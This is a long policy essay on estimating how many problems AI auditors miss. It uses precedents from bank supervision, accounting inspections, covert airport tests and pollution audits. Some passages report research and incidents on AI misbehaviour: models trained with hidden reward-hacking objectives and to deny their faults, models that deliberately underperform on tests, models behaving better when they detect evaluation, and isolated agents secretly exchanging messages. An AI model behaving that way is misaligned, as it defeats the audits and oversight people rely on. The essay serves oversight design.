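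Feinstein warned that the absolute rates are less reliable than comparisons between examiners. In effect, the model identifies the best examiners in the data and measures everyone else against them. Their estimated detection rates ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version of the model. He proposed giving a set of reference cases to examiners known to be outstanding, to provide a firmer benchmark.

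This method would be very hard to use on AI audits because there are too few of them and developers choose their own auditors. If an auditor examines only one developer, and nobody else examines that developer, no statistical method can distinguish a careful company from a careless auditor. Assigning auditors to developers, which California's expert panel asked the state to consider, would help if the assignments changed from time to time. Even then, collecting enough audits for a useful estimate might take many years.

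### How much depends on the examiner

American banks provide a good test of whether two supervisors judge the same company alike. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two groups rated the same banks. The turns follow the calendar, so banks should not be systematically in worse condition when federal supervisors examine them.

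Federal and state supervisors both rate banks from 1, the best, to 5. The rating covers a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market risk. Agarwal and colleagues report in a 2013 version of the paper that, in data from 1996 to 2010, federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors partly offset this by raising ratings more often. The two groups differed most over management, which probably leaves the most room for judgement.

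A rating depends on the problems examiners see and how seriously they take them, though it isn't a count of findings. The gap between state and federal ratings doesn't by itself show which supervisors were right, since the federal ones might have been too harsh. But banks failed more often, and cost more to close, in states where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. A larger gap at a particular bank also predicted later trouble there. This suggests that state supervisors were underrating real problems, although other differences between the states could explain part of the pattern.

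Agarwal and colleagues found that state bank supervisors were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. Both causes could matter for AI, because California may worry about harming an industry that employs many of its residents, and a new agency may struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. The researchers found no sign that state supervisors went easy on banks in the hope of working for them later.

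Examiners within a single agency also differ. Macher, Mayo and Nickerson studied 14,162 inspections of drug factories by 783 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators between 1990 and 2003. After adjusting for differences between factories and their products, they found that some investigators were 30% more likely than the median to impose a sanction, and others were 20% less likely. Training and recent experience explained part of the variation. The study measured only the most serious of three possible outcomes, so some investigators may have noticed the same faults as their colleagues but judged them less severely.

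Even a single inspector is not consistent over a day. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessments*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) examined thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited fewer violations the more time they had already spent inspecting that day, and when a visit was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time. They cited more if the previous place they visited had done badly. An inspector's schedule doesn't change how clean a restaurant is, so it must have affected what inspectors noticed or chose to write down. An AI audit lasts much longer than a restaurant visit, but its auditors could still rush the last few systems before the report is due.

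Detailed procedures reduce these differences but don't remove them. GAO, the agency that audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed how the NRC identifies problems at nuclear plants. NRC staff follow set procedures but must use professional judgement at several points, such as when classifying an issue.

Overseers can also know about a problem and leave it out of their reports. In 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen obtained confidential reports by a nuclear industry body that inspects its members' plants. Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had access to these findings, but the NRC's public reports mentioned fewer than half of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. Public Citizen opposed nuclear power, and the NRC may have had good reason to consider some of the faults trivial. Still, anyone who counted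 known problems from the NRC's public reports would have missed many of them.

### Deficiency rates in financial auditing

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) publishes one of the best-known statistics of this kind. It oversees the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets, and its inspectors review audits those firms have finished. The closest equivalent for AI would be an agency that checked the work of AI auditors, as California's Government Operations Agency might do.

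The PCAOB's headline figure is the share of the audits it reviewed with at least one serious deficiency. A deficiency is serious if the inspectors judge that the accounting firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed the audit report. The rate was 34% for inspections in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest American firms, it fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024.

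The 39% rate of serious deficiencies in 2024 covers only the audits that the PCAOB inspected. It is probably higher than the rate would be for a random sample of audits, at least if inspectors reviewed the same amount of each one. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. It chooses many of the audits because they seem risky, for example because a client's business is complicated, and picks others at random. Inspectors usually review only parts of each audit, and they often choose the parts where mistakes are most likely.

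As the rate rose, people disagreed about what it meant. Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, called the 2022 level unacceptable and told firms to improve. Firms reply that the PCAOB focuses its inspections on difficult audits, so its results don't represent their work as a whole. They also point out that a deficient audit doesn't mean the client's accounts were wrong. For example, an auditor might fail to check a warehouse properly even though all the goods were there.

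The firms are right that the rate can't be applied to all audits. But selecting riskier audits would explain a rise from 34% to 46% in two years only if the PCAOB also became better at choosing bad audits or stricter in judging them. The firms are also right that accounts can be correct even when the audit was deficient, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. Investors pay for an audit so that they don't have to rely on the accounts happening to be correct, and an error may stay hidden because the auditor did not check.

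The rise still has several possible explanations. Firms may have done worse work while they were losing experienced staff and many employees were working from home. Inspectors may also have become stricter, or better at spotting weak evidence. The rate alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. A rate of 40% means that 40% of the reviewed audits were deficient if inspectors caught every deficient one, but 80% if they caught only half.

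A change in the mix of firms can also move the rate. Suppose 20% of the large firms' audits and 60% of the small firms' audits have deficiencies. If the PCAOB draws half of its sample from each group, the overall rate is 40%. If it draws 60% from large firms the next year, the rate falls to 36% even though no firm has improved. The mix could easily shift this way because many small firms are not inspected every year. Separate figures for large and small firms would avoid this problem, and a random sample of audits, reported on its own each year, would too.

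The rate also doesn't reflect how many deficiencies each audit has. A firm that went from five deficiencies per audit to one would have done much better work, but its rate would still be 100%. A total count would show the improvement, but only if inspectors agreed on what counts as one deficiency.

### What counts as one finding

AI auditors will also have to decide how to count findings. Suppose three products use a developer's monitoring system, which fails to record what agents do with four tools. An auditor could report one finding about the monitoring system, three about the products, or 12 about the combinations of product and tool. If a single wrong setting caused all the failures, one correction could resolve all 12 findings.

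The best unit for counting findings depends on the purpose. Counting by cause shows engineers how many separate corrections they need to make, while counting by affected product better shows how far a problem has spread. A programme could list each cause once and state how many products it affects, but it should keep the same rule every year. Otherwise, merging 12 findings into one would look like a 92% improvement.

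The Illinois Act leaves much of this to auditors. They must describe any "material deviation" from the developer's safety framework, but one auditor might treat five missed tests as five deviations and another might treat them as a single failure to follow the testing policy. Auditors may also disagree about how serious a deviation must be to count as "material", so a difference between two companies' totals could come entirely from differences between their auditors.

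Nuclear inspectors face a similar choice when a plant falls short of what the NRC expects. According to another audit of the NRC, they must decide whether the safety or security significance is minor or more than minor. Suppose inspectors identify 100 problems and would normally rate 60 of them minor. If they become slightly stricter and rate only 50 minor, the number of more serious findings rises by 25%, from 40 to 50, even though the plants haven't changed.

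Severity weights can stop minor findings from dominating the total. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, used a weighted count of findings from 2022 to 2024 to rank the 13 nuclear sites with the worst records. The group could weight the findings because the NRC grades most of them by colour. But any ranking of this kind depends on the weights as well as the findings.

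Suppose one AI developer has 20 minor findings and another has two severe ones. If a severe finding counts ten times as much as a minor one, the developers tie at 20 points. With a weight of five, the first developer looks twice as bad, and with a weight of 20, the second does. Nobody has enough experience of AI failures to know which weight is right. Publishing the number of findings at each grade would be more honest and would let readers compare them, although a developer with many minor findings and few severe ones may still be hard to rank.

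### When the number of findings is informative

The best case for counting findings is that all of these difficulties can be reduced. If auditors use the same definitions and grades every year, and someone knows their detection rate, dividing the number of findings by that rate gives an estimate of how many problems exist. Twenty findings at a detection rate of 50% imply about 40 problems, and the same number at 10% implies about 200.

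Even a rough estimate of the detection rate can be useful. If the rate is between 40% and 60%, 20 findings imply roughly 33 to 50 problems. But if it could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the same findings imply 40 to 400 problems, a range so wide that it is almost useless. Programmes can narrow the range by testing their auditors, for instance on systems with known faults.

An estimate of undetected problems should allow for those that auditors miss in the work they examine. In an article about NRC inspections, the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote that inspectors examine perhaps one task in 20 at a nuclear plant, so each problem they find represents 19 others that nobody detected. This would be right if the inspected tasks were typical and the inspectors found every problem in them. The estimate is too high if inspectors choose the riskiest tasks, because the other 19 should have fewer problems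 on average, and too low if they overlook problems in the tasks they examine. The NRC would need evidence on both points to know which error is larger.

Evaluators can judge a trend without knowing the detection rate, as long as the rate stays about the same. If the same auditors run the same tests with the same access, and findings fall by half, the number of problems has probably fallen by about half too. Keeping the rate steady will be hard in AI, because last year's tests might miss new problems in a much more capable model. One compromise is to repeat a fixed set of tests every year and report the results separately from those of new tests.

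Findings are also useful without an estimate of the total number of problems. Unlike a completed audit that reports nothing, a real finding proves that at least one problem exists, and a good description of it gives engineers something specific to correct.

With enough information, a programme could estimate the detection rate separately for each grade of severity. Suppose that auditors find eight severe problems and 12 minor ones, and that in tests they catch 80% of severe problems but only 20% of minor ones. The best estimate is that they have missed two severe problems and 48 minor ones. A regulator could reasonably leave most of the minor ones until the next audit and send the auditors back to look for the two severe ones.

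## Measuring what auditors miss

Auditors can't list the problems they overlooked, so estimating their detection rate requires information from outside the audit. Four practical methods can provide it. An organiser can plant known problems and count how many the auditors find, or hire a second team and compare the two teams' findings. A more reliable examiner can repeat part of the work. After an incident, investigators can trace the cause and ask whether an earlier audit should have found it.

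### Planted problems

To run this kind of test, someone other than the auditors puts known faults into a copy of a system or into a sample of its records. The auditors know that a test may happen, but not what the faults are. Afterwards the organiser compares their findings with the list:

**detection rate ≈ planted problems found ÷ problems planted**

The faults planted at an AI developer might include a monitoring system with one alarm disconnected, a safety report whose figures don't match the underlying results, or a model trained to behave badly in certain situations. The organiser should give a regulator the list of planted faults before the audit starts. Otherwise, a developer could dismiss an embarrassing real finding by claiming to have planted it.

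The estimate is imprecise unless there are many planted problems. If auditors find seven out of ten, the best estimate of their detection rate is 70%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. If their true rate were 35%, they would find seven or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 93%, they would find seven or fewer about as rarely. Finding 70 out of 100 would narrow the interval to between 60% and 79%. If auditors found all ten out of ten, the interval would still extend down to 69%.

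This uncertainty also affects estimates of how many real problems the auditors missed. If the same auditors recorded 14 real problems, a detection rate of 70% would imply 20 in total, of which they missed six. But the interval from 35% to 93% implies a total between 15 and 40, so they might have missed anywhere from one to 26.

American airport security has used planted problems for many years. In a covert test, someone tries to carry a forbidden item through a checkpoint, and the screeners are in the position of the auditors. The Washington Times (2015) reported that 96% of the contraband got through in one set of tests, a detection rate of 4%.

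The Department of Homeland Security blamed the result on specially trained testers. Its inspector general, John Roth, replied that the testers were ordinary auditors. AI auditors who did badly could similarly claim that the test was unusually hard, so outside experts should agree on how hard the planted problems are before the test begins.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that screens passengers, had already found similar failures in its own covert tests, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*, told senators that his office had carried out eight covert-testing audits since 2004. Measuring a detection rate repeatedly doesn't raise it unless someone acts on the results.

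The choice of what to plant also affects the rate. Johnson (2019) told Congress in *Aviation Security* that the TSA had taken steps to base its covert tests more closely on risk. A change in procedure can make an old result obsolete. In 2025 the government began letting passengers keep their shoes on. *A security warning, buried*, from CBS News, reports that after a later round of covert tests, investigators questioned whether the scanners could detect threats hidden in footwear well enough to justify the change. An AI developer that gives its agents a new tool would need a new test for the same reason.

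In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues also tried this method on a language model. They trained it with a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (seeking high scores in training without doing the task as intended). They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model, and three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). This was a useful demonstration, but it measured the teams' success rate poorly, because three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, and all four teams were looking for the same planted problem.

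In another 2025 experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained four versions of a model to show each one, making 56 models. They also trained every model not to admit its behaviour when asked. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

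The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which used a second AI model to produce many varied prompts. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

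Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. Using only conversation, the agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but identified a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. The overall detection rate therefore depends on the mix of planted problems. Auditors who find 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones would find 74% of the problems in a test with eight easy and two hard, but only 26% of real problems if two are easy and eight are hard.

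The 35.5% rate is also less precise than it may look. It comes from 896 investigations, but these covered only 14 behaviours, all planted in the same underlying model. Another 14 behaviours could easily give a different rate.

Better access didn't always lead to better detection. The agent sometimes misread the right evidence. For example, when summaries described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent concluded that the model was flattering the user. One tool altered the model's internal workings to make it more honest, but the success rate with that tool fell to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they did not have. Grading audits by access, as Brundage and colleagues propose, therefore can't replace measuring what auditors find.

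These percentages don't apply directly to professional audits. The agent ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a limited budget, so skilled people or stronger models might do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces inside a model. Auditors may also search harder when they expect a test. Spreading planted problems over many audits, without announcing when, would reduce this effect.

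Measuring only the detection rate also rewards guessing. The agent could succeed with one right guess and nine wrong ones, but a developer would have to investigate all ten. Organisers should therefore include some systems without planted faults and publish the false alarm rate alongside the detection rate.

### Two independent audits

Planting problems requires someone to think of them first. Another method is to have two teams audit the same system separately and count the problems both find. Biologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and count the marked fish in the next catch.

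For audits, the formula is:

**total problems ≈ first team's findings × second team's findings ÷ findings in both**

If the first team finds 12 problems, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

| | Second team found it | Second team missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **First team found it** | 6 | 6 |
| **First team missed it** | 4 | 4 (estimated) |

The second team found six of the 12 problems that the first team found, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. By the same reasoning, the first team's rate is 60%, because it found six of the second team's ten. If the second team's ten findings are half of all the problems, there are 20 in total. The teams found 16 different problems between them, so they probably missed four.

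This reasoning works only if the second team is no more likely to find a problem the first team found than one it missed. In practice, both teams find the obvious problems and miss the well-hidden ones. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate is too low.

In the extreme case, there could be 20 more problems that neither team could find. The teams would still report 12 and 10 findings with six in common, so the formula would still give a total of 20 problems, with four missed. The true figures would be 40 and 24, but nobody could detect the error from the two lists.

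AI audit teams are likely to share blind spots, because they may use the same published tests, have the same limits on their access, or lack the same skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because auditors can't examine work that none of them understands. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports his view and notes that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit.

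Both teams could also miss the same behaviour if their tests are easy for the model to recognise. Apollo Research (2026) warns that an AI system that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In August 2026 Transluce reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on whom they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies.

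Chiodo wants auditors to observe models without the models detecting it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems, Krywko reports. Both are right, but Chiodo's suggestion is useful for estimating what auditors miss. A team that studies records of real use is less likely to miss the same problems as a team that runs tests, so two teams with different methods will usually give a better estimate than two with the same method.

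The teams must still examine the same things. If one team looks only at cybersecurity and the other only at how a model treats vulnerable users, their lists will hardly overlap even if both teams are excellent, and the estimate will be far too high. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate. OpenAI's four embedded assessors mostly have different jobs, so comparing their lists would give little information about what they missed.

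The result also depends on which findings the auditors treat as the same. If they matched only five findings instead of six, the estimated total would rise from 20 to 24 and the estimated number missed from four to seven. With seven matches, the estimated number missed would fall to about two. Someone from neither team should do the matching, using a rule both teams accepted in advance.

If the developer fixes the problems the first team found before the second team arrives, the second team can't find them, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. Both teams should therefore work on the same saved version of a system, and neither should see the other's findings until it has submitted its own.

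A few planted problems can help reveal shared blind spots. If the teams have detection rates of 60% and 50% and work independently, together they should miss about 20% of the planted problems. If together they miss 40%, they probably share a blind spot, and the estimate from their real findings is then better treated as a minimum.

### Checking part of an audit again

A full second audit costs about as much as the first. A cheaper method is to choose a random sample of the items that an auditor cleared and have a more reliable examiner check them again:

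**missed problems ≈ items the auditor cleared × share of rechecked items with a problem**

For example, an auditor might examine 60 safeguards, correctly report faults in ten and clear the other 50. If a second examiner rechecks ten of the cleared safeguards and finds faults in two, about ten of the 50 are probably faulty. The auditor would then have found ten of roughly 20 faulty safeguards, a detection rate of about 50%. With such a small sample, however, the true rate could be from 28% to 83%.

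Rechecks can also make auditors more honest. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence, from an experiment in Gujarat that ran alongside the same team's trial of extra inspections. The state required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which gave the auditor a reason to write a good report.

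The experiment covered 473 plants in and around two cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit, whereas plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings again, without announcing their visits.
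- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the colleges.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took measurements at some of the plants under the old system. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed that a plant was within a legal limit. The results were much worse for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the colleges found that 59% did, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they had recorded only about 12% of the total.

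Many of these auditors probably underreported the pollution deliberately, a problem that more training would not have solved. The average fee was well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing all the samples, so some auditors probably never took them. Their readings also clustered just below the limit, where a plant would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more accurately at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the change in their incentives and not from hiring better auditors. However, readings still clustered below the limit more than they should have.

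About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, a 28% reduction according to the summary. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They also faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

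Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue the changes depend on one another. Rechecks do little good if an auditor can still win business by being lenient, and a higher fee may not produce honest work if nobody checks it. Regulators who adopted only the cheapest change might not get the same results.

Under the Illinois Act, each developer chooses and pays its auditor, as firms did under Gujarat's old system. Auditors of AI developers may be more honest than Gujarat's were, particularly if they worry about their reputations, but no one has rechecked their work on this scale. California's expert panel wants the state to consider assigning auditors, which would copy one part of Gujarat's reform. Paying auditors centrally and rechecking their work at random would copy two more.

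Rechecking an AI audit would be harder than remeasuring a plant's smoke. The colleges used the same standard equipment as the auditors, and half of their visits to plants in the new system took place within ten days of the audit. An AI developer might have updated its model by then, so the developer would need to save the version the auditors examined. Whoever rechecked the audit would also need the auditors' evidence, but the Illinois Act lets developers restrict copying and note-taking, which could leave too little to check.

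The second examiner must also be more reliable than the first. If both use the same weak test, they will miss the same problems, and the recheck will wrongly suggest that the auditor missed nothing.

A regulator's reviews of audits can be checked in much the same way. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have the tools independently audited each year for bias by sex, race or ethnicity, and to publish a summary of the audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how well the city had enforced the law in its first two years.

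City officials reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same group and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If all 17 were real and included the city's one, the city detected about 6% of them. If only eight were real, its detection rate would be 12.5%.

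The city had a guide for such reviews and had arranged for technical help from another office, but its reviewers did not use the guide or consult the office about potential violations. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) says the difference between the two counts suggests gaps in the city's review criteria. The Comptroller recommended broader reviews that follow a standard method, and the city agreed to most of the recommendations.

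The Comptroller's staff also ran a small planted-problem test of the complaints system by calling the city's public hotline about automated hiring tools. Operators misdirected 75% of the calls, which never reached the department that enforces the law. The low number of complaints may therefore reflect lost complaints rather than employers obeying the law.

The New York review measured how well officials checked audits, not how well the auditors detected bias. A bias audit could meet every publication rule and still contain wrong figures. To find those errors, someone would have to repeat the calculations from the original data, as the engineering colleges repeated the pollution measurements. California could use both methods, repeating its auditors' work and reviewing how well the agency that oversees them checks audits.

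### Tracing incidents back to earlier audits

The fourth method starts after something has gone wrong. Investigators identify the cause of an incident and then work through three questions about the most recent audit. Was the cause already present? Was it within the audit's scope? If so, did the auditors record it? The detection rate then comes from the causes that the auditors had a chance to find:

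**detection rate ≈ causes recorded ÷ causes that were present and within scope**

Of eight incidents that follow an audit, three might have causes that arose after it, and two might have causes that were present during the audit but outside its scope. If the auditors had recorded the cause of one of the remaining three, their detection rate would be one in three. The two causes outside the scope would show a gap in coverage, which would call for changing what the next audit examines, not hiring more skilful auditors.

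Incidents can reveal kinds of problem that nobody thought to plant and that two teams both missed. But they are a biased sample. If auditors find 16 of 20 problems and the developer fixes all 16, only the other four can cause incidents. Investigators who traced those incidents would conclude that the auditors had found nothing, when their detection rate was 80%. A low detection rate estimated from incidents is therefore weak evidence that an audit was poor, at least when developers fix most of what auditors find.

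Incidents are also an imperfect measure of what auditors miss, because serious ones are rare and a company may not report all of them. Once investigators know the cause of an incident, it can seem more obvious than it was at the time. To reduce this bias, investigators could give the original evidence to auditors who haven't heard about the incident and see whether those auditors notice the problem.

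The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why the scope and timing of an audit matter. It began during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, and METR later found that agents the company meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages. At least part of the failure was therefore in how OpenAI isolated and monitored the agents during its own tests.

An auditor who tested only a finished model could not have found that failure. Such a test shows how the final version behaves under the auditor's conditions, but not what earlier versions did or whether the company's testing environment could contain them. Even if the model was part of the cause, further training might have changed its behaviour before the auditor saw it. Investigators should therefore first check whether any earlier assessment had covered OpenAI's internal tests. If none had, the attack is evidence of a gap in coverage and doesn't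 help measure the auditors' detection rate.

Auditors can close some of this gap by starting earlier. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, describes an approach in which evaluators test a system at intervals throughout its life. They would test a model when it exceeds the previous best results, which may happen during training, and again after major changes following release, such as connecting the model to a new tool.

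Apollo Research argues for outside assessments of the training process. It concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders can, but argues that recognising a model that secretly works against its developers takes different expertise, which outside evaluators could build up and use at several companies. Apollo has a commercial interest in such assessments, but its argument is reasonable. METR has agreed to assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which will be an early test of how much outsiders can find at that stage.

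Once investigators know what caused an incident, the organisers of the next planted-problem test can include a similar fault. If auditors still miss it, they have not yet learned to detect a kind of problem that has already done harm.

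## Judging a programme by the problems it gets fixed

A finding lowers risk only if someone corrects the problem. The share of a developer's problems that an audit programme corrects therefore depends on two rates:

**share of problems corrected = detection rate × share of findings with a working fix**

Suppose one programme finds 20% of the problems and gets 95% of those fixed, while another finds 60% and gets 60% of those fixed. The first has the better record of fixes but has corrected only 19% of all the problems, compared with 36% for the second. Anyone who publishes a measure of fixes should therefore publish an estimate of the detection rate with it.

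### Five ways to count fixes

The closure rate is the simplest measure of fixes, but it can mislead. Suppose auditors record 100 findings at a developer, 90 minor and ten severe. Two years later the developer has closed all the minor findings and none of the severe ones. The closure rate is 90%, but the problems that could do the most harm are all still open. This could easily happen, because minor problems are usually quicker to correct. Someone can update an out-of-date document in an afternoon, but rebuilding a monitoring system might take a team several months.

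Separate rates for each grade would reveal the problem: 100% for minor findings and 0% for severe ones. A weighted rate would help less because, like a weighted count of findings, it depends on the choice of weight. If a severe finding counts as much as ten minor ones, the developer has closed 90 points out of 190, or 47%. If it counts as much as 50, the rate is 15%.

The reason a finding was closed also matters. The developer might have corrected the problem, accepted the risk, or withdrawn the product. Only the first is a fix, though withdrawing a dangerous product may be even better.

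The share of findings closed by their deadlines measures punctuality, but postponing deadlines can raise it. If 20 findings fall due this year and the developer closes 12 on time, the share is 60%. If the auditor postpones six of the other eight until next year, only 14 fall due, and the share rises to 86% although the developer has closed no more findings. Calculating the share from the original deadlines would prevent this.

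The average time to close a finding usually leaves out findings that are still open. In the earlier example, suppose the developer took a month to close each minor finding and the severe ones have been open for 24 months. The average for closed findings is one month. Including the open findings at their current age raises it to 3.3 months, and it will keep rising while they stay open. A clearer figure is the share of findings still open after a year, which is 10% for all findings and 100% for severe ones.

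The average age of open findings has a different flaw. If auditors record 30 new problems tomorrow, the average falls from 24 months to six, although the developer has fixed nothing.

A repeat finding is a problem that an earlier audit also reported. Many repeat findings suggest that developers didn't fix the problems or that the fixes didn't last. But a low number is reassuring only if auditors checked the earlier problems again, and they can easily miss a repeat if they describe the same problem in different words.

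Verified fixes are the best evidence of the five but also the most expensive to count, though testing only a sample reduces the cost. Suppose an outside tester picks 30 of the 90 closed findings at random and finds that six still have the original fault. This would suggest that about 20% of the closures are false and that the developer has really fixed about 72 of the 100 problems. With a sample this small, the true number could be from about 55 to 83.

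For many years GAO, Congress's audit agency, has published the share of its recommendations that agencies carry out within four years, which has usually been around three quarters. GAO's own staff, rather than the agency, decide whether the agency has done enough.

The four-year wait gives agencies time to make difficult changes, but it would be far too long for AI, because the models that auditors examined could be out of use by then. GAO's rate also counts a recommendation to reform a whole agency the same as one to correct a form. And an agency can do everything GAO asked without getting better results if the advice was wrong or dealt with only part of the problem.

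### From an examiner's concern to an order

American bank supervisors have a more elaborate system for turning findings into fixes than anything in the AI laws of 2026. At the Federal Reserve, which supervises many large banks, a finding can pass through five stages:

1. An examiner notices a weakness. If it seems slight, the examiner may only mention it to the bank or include it in a written advisory, and it does not count as a formal finding.
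2. For a more important weakness, supervisors send the bank a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a written notice that it should correct the problem. An urgent one is a "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA).
3. The bank replies with its plans. Some notices set a deadline for the reply, such as 90 days.
4. Supervisors follow the bank's progress through meetings and later examinations. They close the finding once they accept that the bank has corrected the problem.
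5. If the bank makes too little progress, supervisors can lower its ratings or take enforcement action. An informal action may be a memorandum of understanding, in which the bank agrees to make certain changes. Formal actions include orders to stop unsafe practices, fines and the removal of managers.

Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who was a Federal Reserve governor until 2017, explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that a matter requiring attention (MRA) has no immediate consequences by itself. The notice has force because the bank knows that supervisors can escalate. GAO reports that supervisors generally take more severe action as a bank's ratings get worse.

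The system works less well if supervisors don't know when to move to the next stage. GAO found that the Federal Reserve's procedures for moving from a lower-level concern to an enforcement action were often unclear, which may have delayed action. It recommended clarifying them.

### What was open at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw their deposits. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

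The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review, which came out that April. A list by the Federal Reserve gives the subject and date of each one:

| Subject | Open findings | Urgent (MRIAs) | When supervisors issued them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, data and information security | 13 | 5 | June 2019 to December 2022 |
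| Liquidity (having enough cash to meet withdrawals) | 6 | 2 | November 2021 |
| Board, risk management and internal audit | 3 | 3 | May 2022 |
| Lending and loan losses | 3 | 0 | August 2021 to August 2022 |
| Outside suppliers | 2 | 2 | February 2021 and January 2023 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | 0 | June 2022 |
| Interest rate risk | 1 | 0 | November 2022 |
| Trust services | 1 | 0 | November 2022 |

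Supervisors had issued 54 findings since 2019, and the bank had closed 23 of them, or 43%. This is not as bad as it looks, because 16 of the 31 open findings were less than a year old, and some of those problems would have taken any bank a long time to correct. The other 15 are more troubling, because they had been open for more than a year, seven of them for more than two.

Some problems seem to have spread while the bank was supposed to be fixing them. In June 2020, supervisors issued a finding about how the bank controlled access to its computer systems. It was still open in October 2022, when they issued four more on the same subject.

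The large number of findings was partly a result of better supervision, though the bank's problems had also been growing. The hours that supervisors scheduled for SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, even as the bank grew quickly. In 2021 it became large enough to move to a different supervisory programme, and a bigger team took over. Supervisors issued 24 of the 31 findings after that change.

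Supervisors were slow to escalate. They considered lowering the bank's governance rating in November 2021, when they issued the six liquidity findings, but decided to gather more evidence first, partly because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. They did not lower any of its ratings until August 2022, nine months later.

The lower governance rating meant supervisors were expected to take at least informal enforcement action. They began drafting a memorandum of understanding with the bank, but several offices had to agree on the text, and staff waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it. After more than seven months, the memorandum was still a draft when the bank closed.

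The Federal Reserve's ratings of its own supervisors did not reflect these delays. Staff in Washington rated the San Francisco office's work "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2018 to 2022, and in 2022 they praised the SVB team for its "superior ability".

### Problems left open or problems underrated

On one reading of the case, supervisors found the problems but failed to get them fixed. The open findings covered liquidity, risk management and interest rates, which all contributed to the bank's failure. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also noted that supervisors identified weaknesses but did not lower the bank's ratings until August 2022 (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

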